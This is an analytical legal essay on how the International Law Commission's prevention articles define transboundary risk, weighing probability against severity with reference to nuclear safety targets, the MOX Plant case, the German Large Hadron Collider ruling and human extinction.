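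The states might not need to settle whether the loss of the stock would be disastrous. If scientists expect the pollution to destroy the stock, the harm is highly probable and only has to be significant. The word "disastrous" matters only if the collapse is unlikely, for example because it would take a rare combination of heat and pollution. The downstream state would then have to argue that the permanent loss of a food source is a harm of very great magnitude even if nobody dies. The texts do not rule this out, because harm includes harm to the environment, but they give the argument little direct support.

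Human extinction passes all four tests. It is transboundary harm, even though the term suggests fumes or water crossing from one country into the next, because Article 2(c) requires only that the harm occur in a place under another State's jurisdiction or control. Extinction would cause harm in every such place. Deaths inside the State of origin would not count towards transboundary harm, but this makes no practical difference because deaths in every other State would count.

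The 2016 articles fit human extinction poorly because they presuppose that some states survive to help others. The prevention articles avoid this problem because their duties apply before the harm occurs. The case for putting prevention before compensation is also strongest for extinction, since no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

### The loss of a city and the loss of humanity

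Article 2(a) has no category above "disastrous", so it does not distinguish human extinction from a disaster that leaves survivors. A low probability of either falls under the same wording and triggers the same kinds of duty. Many people would regard extinction as a different kind of loss, because nobody would remain to rebuild and no later generations would be born. The definition of harm does not mention future generations.

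Other parts of the text reflect some of the differences. If a reactor accident could destroy one foreign city, there may be only one State likely to be affected. If an activity could kill everyone, every other State is likely to be affected and has its own right to notification and consultation. The number of States with these rights depends on how far the harm spreads, not on whether humanity survives it, so a worldwide epidemic from which most people recovered could give just as many States the same rights.

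The International Law Commission also wrote, in its commentary on Article 3, that greater harm calls for greater care to prevent it. On that principle, a state must do more to prevent human extinction than to prevent the loss of a city. The same commentary refers to "serious or irreversible damage", but that phrase covers a permanently poisoned aquifer as well as extinction. The articles therefore treat extinction as a larger disaster than the loss of a city but set no separate rules for it.

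## How probability and severity combine

Extinction is the gravest harm anyone could allege under Article 2(a), but the prevention articles cover an activity only if the harm is also likely enough. In two paragraphs of its commentary, the International Law Commission explained how likelihood and severity combine, but it gave no number for either.

### The two poles and the cases between them

The combined-effect test came from a European code on river pollution. It is met when the probability of an accident and the magnitude of its impact together reach "a level that is deemed significant". The Commission uses "significant" here in a second sense, for a combination of probability and harm large enough to justify duties. A one-in-a-billion chance of sinking a neighbour's fishing boat is too small to be called a significant risk, even though the harm would be significant.

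The word "includes" in Article 2(a) signals that its two descriptions, a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, are the ends of a spectrum. Activities between them also count if the combined effect of their probability and severity is large enough. Suppose an ageing dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a failure that would kill 50 people across the border. Few people would call that probability high, and 50 deaths may fall short of a disaster. The dam matches neither description, but its owner's government could hardly maintain that it poses no significant risk.

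The Commission also marked one limit. It wrote that the definition would exclude activities with "a very low probability of causing significant transboundary harm". Together with the two poles, this settles four of the six combinations below:

| Probability | Significant but not disastrous harm | Disastrous harm |
|---|---|---|
| High | inside | inside |
| Low | not addressed | inside |
| Very low | outside | not addressed |

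A low probability of merely significant harm must be judged case by case under the combined-effect test. The bottom right-hand cell is harder to judge because the Commission's wording supports arguments on both sides.

The exclusion probably does not cover disasters, although it might if read literally, since every disastrous harm is also significant. The sentence is part of the Commission's description of the high-probability pole and directly follows a reference to harm that is "not disastrous" but "still significant", so it limits only that pole. A better argument for excluding disasters of very low probability is that the Commission wrote "low" when it described disasters and "very low" a few lines later, so it presumably saw a difference between them. On that view, a very low probability is less than Article 2(a) requires.

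The main argument for inclusion is that the word "includes" leaves the definition's list open, so an activity can qualify without matching either kind of risk listed. The drafting history gives this argument a little support. The words "very low" in Barboza's 1990 report would have put the bottom right-hand cell inside the definition, and the Commission neither adopted nor rejected them.

Later texts have not filled the gap. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ held that the existence of a risk depends on the probability or foreseeability of harm and on its severity, "combined". The court borrowed this wording from a 2024 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and added no formula. It also said that these are to be weighed "among other factors", which is hard to reconcile with a purely arithmetical test. A month later, the Institute of International Law adopted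 a resolution on the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. The resolution, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), repeats both forms of risk in Article 2(a) almost word for word and adds that they include long-term impacts, but it does not define "low".

### Multiplying the two

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. An activity then falls within the definition if p × m ≥ T, where p is the yearly probability of the accident, m is the harm it would do and T is a threshold. The product is the expected harm, meaning the average loss per year over a very long run. Here are four invented activities, with all the harm falling on other states:

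| Activity | Yearly probability | Harm if it happens | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $20 million in damage | $10 million |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 deaths | 1 death |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | $20 million in damage | $200 |
| D | 1 in a billion | 8 billion deaths | 8 deaths |

(D's true figure is slightly lower, because deaths inside the State of origin do not count as transboundary harm.)

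A belongs at the high-probability end and B at the low-probability end. C has the same probability as B and the same damage as A. Whether the Commission's express exclusion covers C depends on whether 1 in 100,000 is "very low" or "low". If probability is multiplied by damage, the label doesn't matter, because C's expected loss of $200 a year is far below any plausible threshold.

Comparing A with B requires putting a monetary value on a life. If a death counts as $10 million, the two activities carry equal risk, and if it counts for more, B carries the greater risk. The articles provide no common unit for harm to persons, property and the environment, and without one a formula could not rank a chemical spill against a dead lake.

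B and D can be compared directly because both are measured in deaths. B's expected toll is 1 death a year and D's is 8, so if B is a significant risk, D must be a larger one. A government would then have to notify every other state in the world about a one-in-a-billion danger, even if it had never thought of notifying anyone.

There are good reasons to read the commentary as multiplying probability by harm. If the threshold is, say, $1 million a year and a death counts as $10 million, A and B fall inside and C outside, as the Commission's text would suggest. The formula also produces a spectrum without any further rule, since a proportionate rise in harm can offset each fall in probability.

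But "combined effect" does not mean "product". Article 2(a) works with grades such as "high", "low", "significant" and "disastrous", and grades cannot be multiplied. Nor do experts who use numbers always multiply them. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, summarized a survey of nuclear regulators and safety organisations, and the Dutch rules they list combine the two factors in two different ways:

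- For radiation doses, the trade-off is roughly proportional. An accident expected at least once in ten years may expose an adult outside the plant to 0.1 millisieverts. For accidents rarer than once in 10,000 years the figure is 100 millisieverts, so a danger a thousand times rarer may be a thousand times larger.
- For deaths, the permitted probability falls with the square of the number killed. An accident that kills 100 people may have a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million. One that kills 1,000 may have a probability of only 1 in a billion, which is a hundred times smaller for a toll ten times larger.

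The Dutch rule for deaths gives large accidents more weight than multiplying probability by severity would. Applied to the invented cases, it would enormously widen D's lead over B. The rule was not designed for extinction, and it limits how much risk a plant may pose, whereas Article 2(a) determines when a state's duties begin. Still, it shows that a combined-effect test in actual use need not be a simple product. A state that relied on the Commission's words alone could defend either Dutch method.

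### A minimum probability

The other formal reading also requires p × m to reach T, but it adds a minimum probability, below which no risk counts, however severe the harm. With a minimum of 1 in 10 million a year, A and B still meet the definition, C still does not because its product is too small, and D no longer does because its probability is too low.

The Commission's stated purpose supports a minimum probability, because it wanted the duties to be "sufficiently limited" not to attach to "virtually any activity". If B's single expected death per year is enough, then an activity that could kill everyone on Earth qualifies at any yearly probability above 1 in 8 billion. A government could hardly prove that the risk from a laboratory working with dangerous viruses is below that level. Anyone who could describe how an ordinary activity might lead to human extinction might then claim that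 the articles applied, and the word "low" would no longer exclude anything.

This is a serious objection to multiplying probability by severity, but setting a minimum probability is not the only answer. Most activities have no credible way of killing everyone, and a rule on how much evidence is required for a claimed risk would exclude many far-fetched claims without such a minimum. It would not exclude D if there were good evidence for the one-in-a-billion figure.

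The wording gives little support for a minimum probability. The Commission set an explicit minimum for harm, which must be at least "significant", and could have set one for probability too. When it did exclude very low probabilities, it did so for significant harm. A fixed minimum would also treat risks of similar probability very differently. If it were 1 in 10 million, a 1-in-9-million chance of killing 10 million people would count, while a 1-in-11-million chance of killing everybody would not, although its expected toll is more than 600 times higher. The difference between those two probabilities is well within the error of any calculation. Such a calculation also holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as *Probing the improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out.

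So the text compels neither reading. It does require a decision-maker to let greater harm make up for lower probability, which counts against a floor set anywhere near the risks of ordinary industrial disasters. A state could argue in good faith for or against a much lower floor, somewhere between B and D.

### One plant or a hundred

The probability of an accident depends on the period and the number of plants it covers, and the definition specifies neither. B's risk of 1 in 100,000 is for one plant in one year. Over a working life of 40 years, the chance of at least one accident is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. If a country runs 100 such plants for 40 years, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 4%. Many people would call the first figure very low and the last uncomfortably high, although both describe the same technology run to the same standard.

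The unit being assessed can also decide whether a risk meets a minimum probability. If the minimum is 1 in 10 million a year, D's risk of 1 in a billion is a hundred times too low. But if 100 operators carry on the same activity, their combined risk is 1 in 10 million a year, which just meets the minimum. A State of origin that wanted to avoid the articles could assess each operator separately, while a worried neighbouring State would add their risks together.

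The structure of the prevention articles favours measuring risk plant by plant for most purposes, because a state authorizes a particular project, assesses its effects and notifies its neighbours about it. But the definition of risk does not limit "activity" to a single installation, and a government that decides to build a fleet of reactors has in one sense decided on a single activity.

The ICJ's climate opinion supports, at most by analogy, a neighbour who wants to add up the accident risks of several reactors. According to the United Nations text of the opinion, states must assess the possible cumulative effects of activities under their jurisdiction or control, because activities that are insignificant in isolation may do significant harm in interaction with others. The court was dealing with greenhouse gases, which mix in one atmosphere, so each source worsens the damage done by the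 rest. More reactors make an accident more likely, but reactors in different places do not normally make one another's accidents worse.

Nuclear regulators have faced the same difficulty. They have traditionally set targets for each reactor, largely because engineers analysed reactors one at a time. Gordon and colleagues recount that the 2011 accidents at Fukushima Daiichi drew attention to the possibility that several reactors and spent-fuel pools on one site might fail together. Practice still varies. South Korea calculates the risk of death for each reactor. Britain calculates it for the whole site, but calculates the risk of radiation doses from accidents for each facility. None of these methods covers all the reactors in a country or in the world.

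### How low is "low" for a reactor?

Nuclear power is the best practical guide to what "low" means, because the Commission gave it as an example of an ultra-hazardous activity and because regulators have quantified its risks. The figures come from probabilistic safety assessment, in which engineers trace the chains of failures that could follow an initial fault and estimate how often each chain would occur. They usually report how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material would then escape. The second figure is lower because the containment building may hold even if the core melts.

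Many countries use a figure of about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release. The table gives some of the targets and limits that Gordon and colleagues list:

| Country | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (early releases only) |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
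| Hungary, existing plants | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hungary, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Netherlands, new plants | 1 in 1 million | "practically eliminated" (early releases) |

Not all countries define a large radioactive release the same way. Japan and Finland define it as more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive isotope. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (IAEA, 2025) lists other possible definitions, such as a share of the reactor's radioactive contents or a dose to the most exposed person outside the site. It also records a Russian target of 1 in 10 million for releases that would require measures to protect the public beyond the planned zone.

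If reactors are a standard case of the low-probability clause, "low" must include them. A lower limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would exclude most modern plants. The targets suggest that "low" extends down to about 1 in a million per reactor-year, the probability many regulators expect for a large release. This is an inference from nuclear practice, as the Commission cited no such figures, and a release that regulators classify as large need not be disastrous in the sense of Article 2(a).

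A plant that meets its safety target can still fall within the definition. The targets describe how safe a plant should be once its designers and operators have taken precautions. Article 2(a) determines whether the state has to require precautions and consult its neighbours about them. If good safety work removed a plant from the articles, a state could release itself from its other duties by performing some of them, and its neighbours would lose their right to be consulted just when they wanted to check whether the work was as good as claimed.

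"Practical elimination" is the closest thing in nuclear regulation to a minimum probability. The IAEA's guide explains that designers must show that a sequence of events leading to an early or large release is physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely to arise". The guide attaches no number to "extremely unlikely". Regulators let designers treat such an accident as eliminated only after this demonstration, which must rest on features of the plant, so a State of origin could not use the concept to avoid making one.

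Some regulators do have a level of risk below which they stop seeking further reductions. For accidents that kill 100 people, Britain has a basic level of 1 in 100,000 a year and an objective of 1 in 10 million. New sites should at least meet the basic level, and the regulator will generally not spend its resources seeking improvements beyond the objective. Switzerland allows a change to a plant if, among other conditions, it adds less than 1 in 100 million a year to the frequency of a large early release. Hungary allows no increase in risk from such changes. These rules direct regulators' effort, and the British one is for accidents of a particular size, so they are poor evidence that a one-in-a-billion danger to all of humanity would be negligible. D is a hundred times less probable than the British objective but would kill 80 million times as many people.

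Neighbouring states may not accept such a cut-off even for reactors. *Hinkley Point C*, an expert statement by Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, covers a reactor design planned for south-west England. The calculated probability of a severe accident with a high caesium release was below 1 in 10 million a year. The agency said that such accidents could not be excluded and should have been part of the assessment. It regarded calculated probabilities for rare events as indicative only, since some hazards cannot be included in the calculation. It found that a severe accident at the site could require official intervention in Austria, and recommended that Britain study a worst-case release before granting further permissions. The two governments could have agreed on the probability and still disagreed about whether such accidents needed to be assessed.

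### The case for and against leaving out numbers

A numerical threshold in Article 2(a) would have had to cover dams, pipelines, chemical plants, rockets and technologies that did not yet exist. Governments were unlikely to agree on one, because they cannot agree on a number even for reactors, which are much alike everywhere. The core-damage figures in the table differ by a factor of 100, and regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. A fixed threshold would also have encouraged operators to produce calculations that came out just below it. General terms let a state take account of the site, the people exposed and the quality of the evidence.

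The International Law Commission gave a different reason for the combined-effect test as a whole. It wanted to keep the burden on states reasonable and to balance the interests of the states concerned. That is a good reason to have a threshold but a weaker reason to leave it vague, because a published number would limit a state's burden more reliably than a word whose meaning a neighbouring state can contest.

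The objection to general terms is that they can make a dispute impossible to decide. Suppose two States accept the same study, which puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 50 million and the toll at 200,000 deaths. One says this is a low probability of disastrous harm, and the other says the probability is too low to count. The expected toll is 0.004 deaths a year, but neither State has agreed to multiply probability by severity, and there is no threshold to compare the result with. The fact-finding commission provided for in Article 19 could check the study, but it could not settle whether 1 in 50 million is "low", because that is not a question of fact. In practice the uncertainty favours the State of origin, which makes the first assessment and can authorize the project unless someone persuades it otherwise.

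The objection is strongest for very improbable disasters and much weaker elsewhere. Courts regularly apply words such as "significant" without a number, as the ICJ did when it found no risk of significant transboundary harm in Nicaragua's dredging. No reasonable tribunal would have trouble with A or B, or with C, whatever label it gave C's probability. A wrong answer would also do limited harm, because a neighbour that wins the argument gains an assessment, information and consultations but cannot veto the project. States that want more certainty could write a probability into a treaty with their neighbours. For a danger like D, which would affect every state, the treaty would have to include all of them.

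## When an uncertain danger counts as a risk

Two states can argue about whether 1 in 50 million is a "low" probability only if they agree on the figure. For many dangers, nobody has a figure, or experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands. Article 2(a) does not require anyone to have calculated the probability, so the states must first decide how much anyone must know about a danger before it counts as a risk.

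Suppose the chemical plant on the border river keeps its solvent in steel tanks of a common type. Engineers have decades of failure records for such tanks and put the chance of a burst at 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a small but known probability. The downstream state may think the tanks are too dangerous, but both governments agree on what could go wrong and roughly how often.

Now suppose the company wants to add a new compound to the solvent. Laboratory tests suggest that the compound may corrode the welds, but nobody has stored it for more than a year. The danger is plausible but has no agreed probability, with estimates of the yearly chance of a burst ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million.

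A resident downstream then writes to the government that vibrations from the plant might set off a volcano. The region has no volcano, and no geologist has suggested how this could happen, though nobody can prove that it never will. An eruption is therefore a bare possibility. If bare possibilities counted as risks, the prevention articles would apply to virtually every activity, which the Commission wanted to avoid.

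The corrosion is the hard case, and such cases are common. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking warnings about AI seriously, observes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on. Because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgment.

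### The properly informed observer

The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 1 defines risk objectively, as the appreciation of possible harm that "a properly informed observer had or ought to have had". The observer is imaginary and need not share the beliefs of the company or the government. The definition covers both what informed people knew at the time and what they would have learned if they had looked.

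Harm therefore does not prove that there was a risk. If the compound destroys the welds through a reaction that no chemist could have predicted, the plant carried no risk in the sense of the articles, and the upstream state did not breach them by failing to give notice. The hidden catastrophes that Beesley raised in 1988 thus remain outside the duty of prevention. But the 2001 test covers more dangers than Barboza's 1989 draft, which counted only those that a simple examination could identify. The 2001 test also includes dangers that a properly informed observer would need a laboratory and a specialist's training to identify.

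The test can also count against the State of origin, because an activity can involve a risk even if the people responsible for it underestimated the danger or did not know about it. A company's sincere belief that its welds are sound makes no difference if a competent metallurgist would have doubted them.

An activity that was safe when it began can become risky later. The Commission gives the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, so that continuing to operate it becomes an activity involving risk. It adds that new scientific knowledge might reveal a weakness in a structure or its materials. Although that weakness was there from the start, the articles apply only from the time when an informed observer knew or ought to have known of it.

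A government must therefore keep checking for risky activities. In its commentary on Article 3, the Commission included a duty to identify such activities, which would be of little use if a state could perform it once and stop. The commentary also describes due diligence as including reasonable efforts by a state to learn the facts that relate foreseeably to a planned procedure. For the chemical plant, this presumably means following research on the compound both before and after the permit is issued.

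The standard of a properly informed observer is less helpful when experts disagree. The Commission did not explain whether such an observer adopts the majority view, or what share of dissenting specialists is enough for a danger to count as a risk. The observer would at least know about the disagreement, and the Commission referred to an appreciation of "possible" harm, not probable harm. It is therefore hard to argue that a danger counts only once experts agree.

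### Unforeseeable harm

The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 3 limits these duties. In general, the Commission wrote, a State of origin "does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences" to its neighbours. It also wrote that the degree of harm should be foreseeable, and that the State must know, or should have known, that the activity carries a risk of significant harm.

These limits are consistent with a duty to search for unknown dangers if "unforeseeable" means what a reasonable search would not have revealed, rather than whatever the government happened not to foresee. The words "should have known" support that reading. A state that never asks about the welds cannot call their failure unforeseeable. If it commissions competent tests and they find nothing, it has probably done enough until new evidence appears.

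The low-probability clause covers only disastrous harm, so foreseeing some harm may not be enough. If an informed observer could have predicted that a burst tank would kill fish, but not that it would poison a city, the state had no reason to treat the tank as a potential disaster. But the Commission asked only for foreseeable harm and knowledge of the risk, not for a foreseeable probability. The corroding tanks can meet that condition even though the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, since everyone can see what a burst would do to the city.

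### The precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle does not specify what a state must do or how strong the evidence of a threat must be. In 1990, European and North American governments had adopted a regional declaration at Bergen with similar wording, but it did not limit the measures to cost-effective ones.

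The International Law Commission invoked the precautionary principle in its commentary on Article 3, writing that the duty to take all necessary measures "could involve" steps taken "by way of abundant caution", even without full scientific certainty, to prevent serious or irreversible damage. States need only do this according to their capacity. In its commentary on Article 10, which lists what states should weigh when they consult, the Commission called precaution "a very general rule of conduct of prudence" and inferred that states must keep reviewing their duties of prevention as science advances.

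As an example, the Commission cited the ICJ's 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros dams, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build on the Danube. The Court told the parties to "look afresh" at the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo power plant. But it did not accept that environmental risks undetected when the treaty was signed entitled Hungary to terminate it, and it thought such a vague danger could be dealt with by other means. The Court thus treated an uncertain danger as grounds for further investigation, though not for abandoning the project in that case.

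The Commission's commentary on Article 2, which defines risk, does not mention precaution. A State of origin could therefore argue that the precautionary principle affects only what it must do about dangers that already meet the definition. The wording gives that argument some support, but Article 3 also contains the duty to identify risky activities, and a government that waits for certainty before investigating will miss the dangers the principle was written for. Precaution is thus relevant to the threshold at least as a reason to investigate, but whether it also lowers the threshold is open to dispute.

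### Two readings

On a strict reading, a danger counts as a risk only if there is evidence for a causal path from the activity to the harm. The downstream State would have to show that the compound attacks steel, that this could burst a tank, and that the solvent would reach the city in a dangerous concentration. On a broad reading, a plausible threat of irreversible damage is enough, and the State of origin must then show that the threat is unfounded.

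Article 11 supports the strict reading, because a neighbouring state that fears harm must document reasonable grounds for its belief. The term "low probability" also implies that someone can estimate, at least roughly, how likely the harm is. Such an estimate has no basis without evidence of a mechanism that could cause the harm.

The broad reading fits new technology better. The first evidence that a new kind of activity is dangerous may be an accident, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. The operator also usually holds the relevant data, so requiring the neighbour to prove each step gives the operator a reason to keep the data secret. Counting a danger that turns out to be unreal does much less harm than a ban would, because the neighbour gains no veto.

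### The MOX Plant case

Ireland and the United Kingdom argued for versions of these readings in 2001, under a different treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. On 3 October the British government authorized a plant at Sellafield, on the coast of the Irish Sea, to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel for nuclear reactors. Ireland began arbitration and asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to suspend the authorization until the arbitrators could take over the case. The operator planned to start the plant around 20 December.

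In *The MOX Plant Case* (ITLOS, 2001), Ireland argued that once plutonium entered the plant, discharges into the sea would follow with irreversible consequences, and that starting the plant was itself nearly irreversible. It said the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to show that no harm would arise. The United Kingdom replied that any risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small", that Ireland had supplied no proof of serious harm, and that the principle did not apply on the facts.

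The tribunal refused the suspension on 3 December because it saw no urgency in the short period before the arbitrators could act. But it found that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to cooperate, and unanimously ordered them to begin consultations at once. They were to exchange information about possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks, and devise measures against pollution as appropriate. Each had to report by 17 December, three days before the planned start.

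Treves was one of several judges who wrote separately about the evidence. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, he regretted that the tribunal had not explained its refusal more fully. He thought the scientific evidence linking the plant to a risk in those few months was too weak even to discuss whether it was conclusive. His view is close to the strict reading, though he applied it only to those months.

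Wolfrum (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum*, accepted the broad reading's main idea but not Ireland's use of it. He wrote that the one generally agreed effect of the precautionary principle is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a state must prove that an activity it wishes to carry on is harmless. He doubted that the principle was settled law, a question international courts have since addressed further. In any case, he thought a court could not use it to decide a request for provisional measures, because a state could then obtain a suspension automatically by arguing "with some plausibility" that its rights were in danger.

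Székely (2001) gave the fullest defence of Ireland's position in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely*. Ireland had chosen him for the case, as the rules allow when a party has no judge of its nationality, so his support is less telling than a permanent member's would be. He objected that the tribunal had given the benefit of the doubt to the United Kingdom, which in his view had offered no evidence for the words "infinitesimally small". He considered the plant's 1993 environmental statement superficial, noting that it contained only the assertions of the company proposing the project. He concluded that, since neither side had convinced the tribunal, it should have suspended the plant because of the uncertainty.

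The order does not settle which reading is right, because the tribunal was deciding whether a few weeks' delay in protection would matter, not whether the plant posed a risk. But it shows that the answer can depend on what the neighbour wants. The tribunal found the evidence too weak to stop the plant but still made the United Kingdom share information and consult. Seven judges (Caminos, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2001) thought this was the most effective measure available and hoped it would produce a common understanding of the science. Similarly, under Article 11 of the prevention articles, a state needs only documented grounds for concern to obtain consultations.

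### A collider and the end of the Earth

Nobody in the MOX case disputed that plutonium is dangerous, but in a dispute over CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, almost every expert denied that the alleged danger existed. CERN had built the Large Hadron Collider, a ring about 27 kilometres long under Swiss and French territory, in which proton beams collide at nearly the speed of light. Under some theories, the collisions might create microscopic black holes, and critics feared that one of these might grow and consume the planet.

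Physicists answered with several safety studies. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), writing for CERN, examined black holes and other hypothetical products of the collisions and found no risk from any of them. KET, a committee of German particle physicists, replied to a public warning by Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen in *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008), which concluded that the collider could not produce black holes that would swallow the Earth. The physicists' main argument was that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere and elsewhere in the universe without destroying the Earth or the stars that astronomers observe.

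A German woman living in Zurich was not persuaded and asked the German courts to make the government, as a member of CERN, seek a limit on the collider's energy. She argued that in the worst case the Earth had less than five years left, and that the state had to act until someone refuted the warning by experiment. Her argument was the most extreme form of the broad reading. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint on 18 February 2010. Its reasons, set out in BVerfG (2010), address uncertain catastrophe more directly than the ILC's commentary does.

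The court was applying the right to life in the German constitution, but its starting point resembles the combined-effect test. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Scientists must be able to exclude, for practical purposes, an apocalyptic outcome of a research project. When the possible harm is catastrophic, a comprehensible possibility that scientists discuss, or that experts cannot entirely exclude, is enough to require suitable precautions, and the state must stop if it is itself taking part in the activity. This threshold is remarkably low, and the court did not define it as a numerical probability.

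The BVerfG nevertheless excluded the complaint, because even a warning of very great harm needs a coherent account of how the harm would occur. A person who gives such a warning had to address the evidence against it, and could not support it with ideas that contradict the established knowledge of the field or with a chain of causes invented for the occasion that nobody can test independently. The complainant had relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which she acknowledged nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The court reasoned that if such claims were enough, opponents could stop any research project by predicting a suitable disaster. It treated doubts of this kind as a residual risk that everyone in a technological society has to bear.

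The court distinguished the collider from its earlier nuclear cases. In those cases, nobody doubted that the radioactivity was lethal, and the only issue was whether engineers could contain it. The MOX plant belongs with the nuclear cases. Ireland could name the material, the sea it would enter and a history of accidents at Sellafield, but it lacked convincing evidence of how much harm the new plant would add. The complainant in the collider case had no accepted account of how the harm would begin.

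The German test therefore lies between the two readings, and it probably fits the prevention articles better than either. It requires a causal account that others can check, just as Article 11 requires a documented explanation. It does not require proof of every step or an agreed probability, which is consistent with the Commission's references to possible harm and scientific uncertainty. Under this test, the corroding tanks count as a risk and the volcano does not. The test gives less guidance on a danger whose mechanism is credible but whose estimated probability ranges from "low" to vanishingly small. In that case, the neighbour can cite precaution as a reason why the State of origin may not simply adopt the lowest estimate.

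A German ruling does not bind other states, and its test is weaker in disputes between governments because it relies heavily on established science, which the government itself evaluates. The court reviewed only whether the government had assessed the experts' views responsibly, because judges cannot resolve a scientific controversy themselves. A neighbouring state owes the State of origin no such deference. It might also object that the experts who know most about a new technology often work for the organization building it, just as CERN's own scientists wrote its safety report.

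### When the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the safety studies, mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. A probability that small might seem to end the discussion, but Ord and colleagues explain why it does not. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

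P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall chance of disaster. The case where it is flawed contributes 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. The overall chance is therefore about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. It would still be about one in a million if the report's estimate were 10⁻⁴⁰.

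The correction matters only for very small figures. Adding the same one in a million to the ordinary tanks' risk of 1 in 10,000 raises it by 1%. Uncertainty about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate close to zero can fall only slightly.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may do better, but it also has failures. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

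Ord and colleagues also describe a flaw in the safety case for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. A study had put the risk from "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the Earth into more strangelets, below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk being calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since nobody would be left to observe a planet that had not survived. Correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger, and their new estimate was below one in a trillion per year.

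The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A critic can reply that 0.15% is an enormous probability for the destruction of the Earth and that a mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and there are no records that could settle the disagreement.

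The formula would turn every bare possibility into a risk if pressed too far, because no argument is certain to be sound. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that it would forbid someone to drop a pencil. They answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Their answer depends on the same condition as the German court's, that a possible error in the safety argument adds to a risk only when there is some reason to expect disaster if the argument fails.

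Where there is such a reason, a State of origin can reduce the doubt by adding independent arguments. A 2008 study of black holes at the collider gave three. The first was that such black holes would decay at once. The second was that if they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge and so be no more dangerous than those that cosmic rays produce. The third was that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would rule out rapid growth. All three arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real. An Article 7 assessment that rests a one-in-a-billion figure on a single model gives a neighbouring State much less assurance, and that State can reasonably ask during consultations for a second model or for reviewers who do not work for the operator.

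## Due diligence that rises with the risk

Article 3 requires the State of origin to take "all appropriate measures" against any danger that counts as a risk. The Commission required due diligence, the care expected of a good government, rather than a set level of safety, and it required more care for greater dangers.

### Best efforts without a guarantee

Lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice explained how a state breaches each. A state breaches an obligation of result if it fails to bring the result about, and an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal. A state that does use all those means has complied with its obligation of conduct even if the harm occurs.

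Article 3 imposes an obligation of conduct, so a state is responsible for failing to take due care, not simply for the fact that harm crossed its border. The International Law Commission illustrated this with a 1986 dispute between Germany and Switzerland, which arose after the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had lacked due diligence because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

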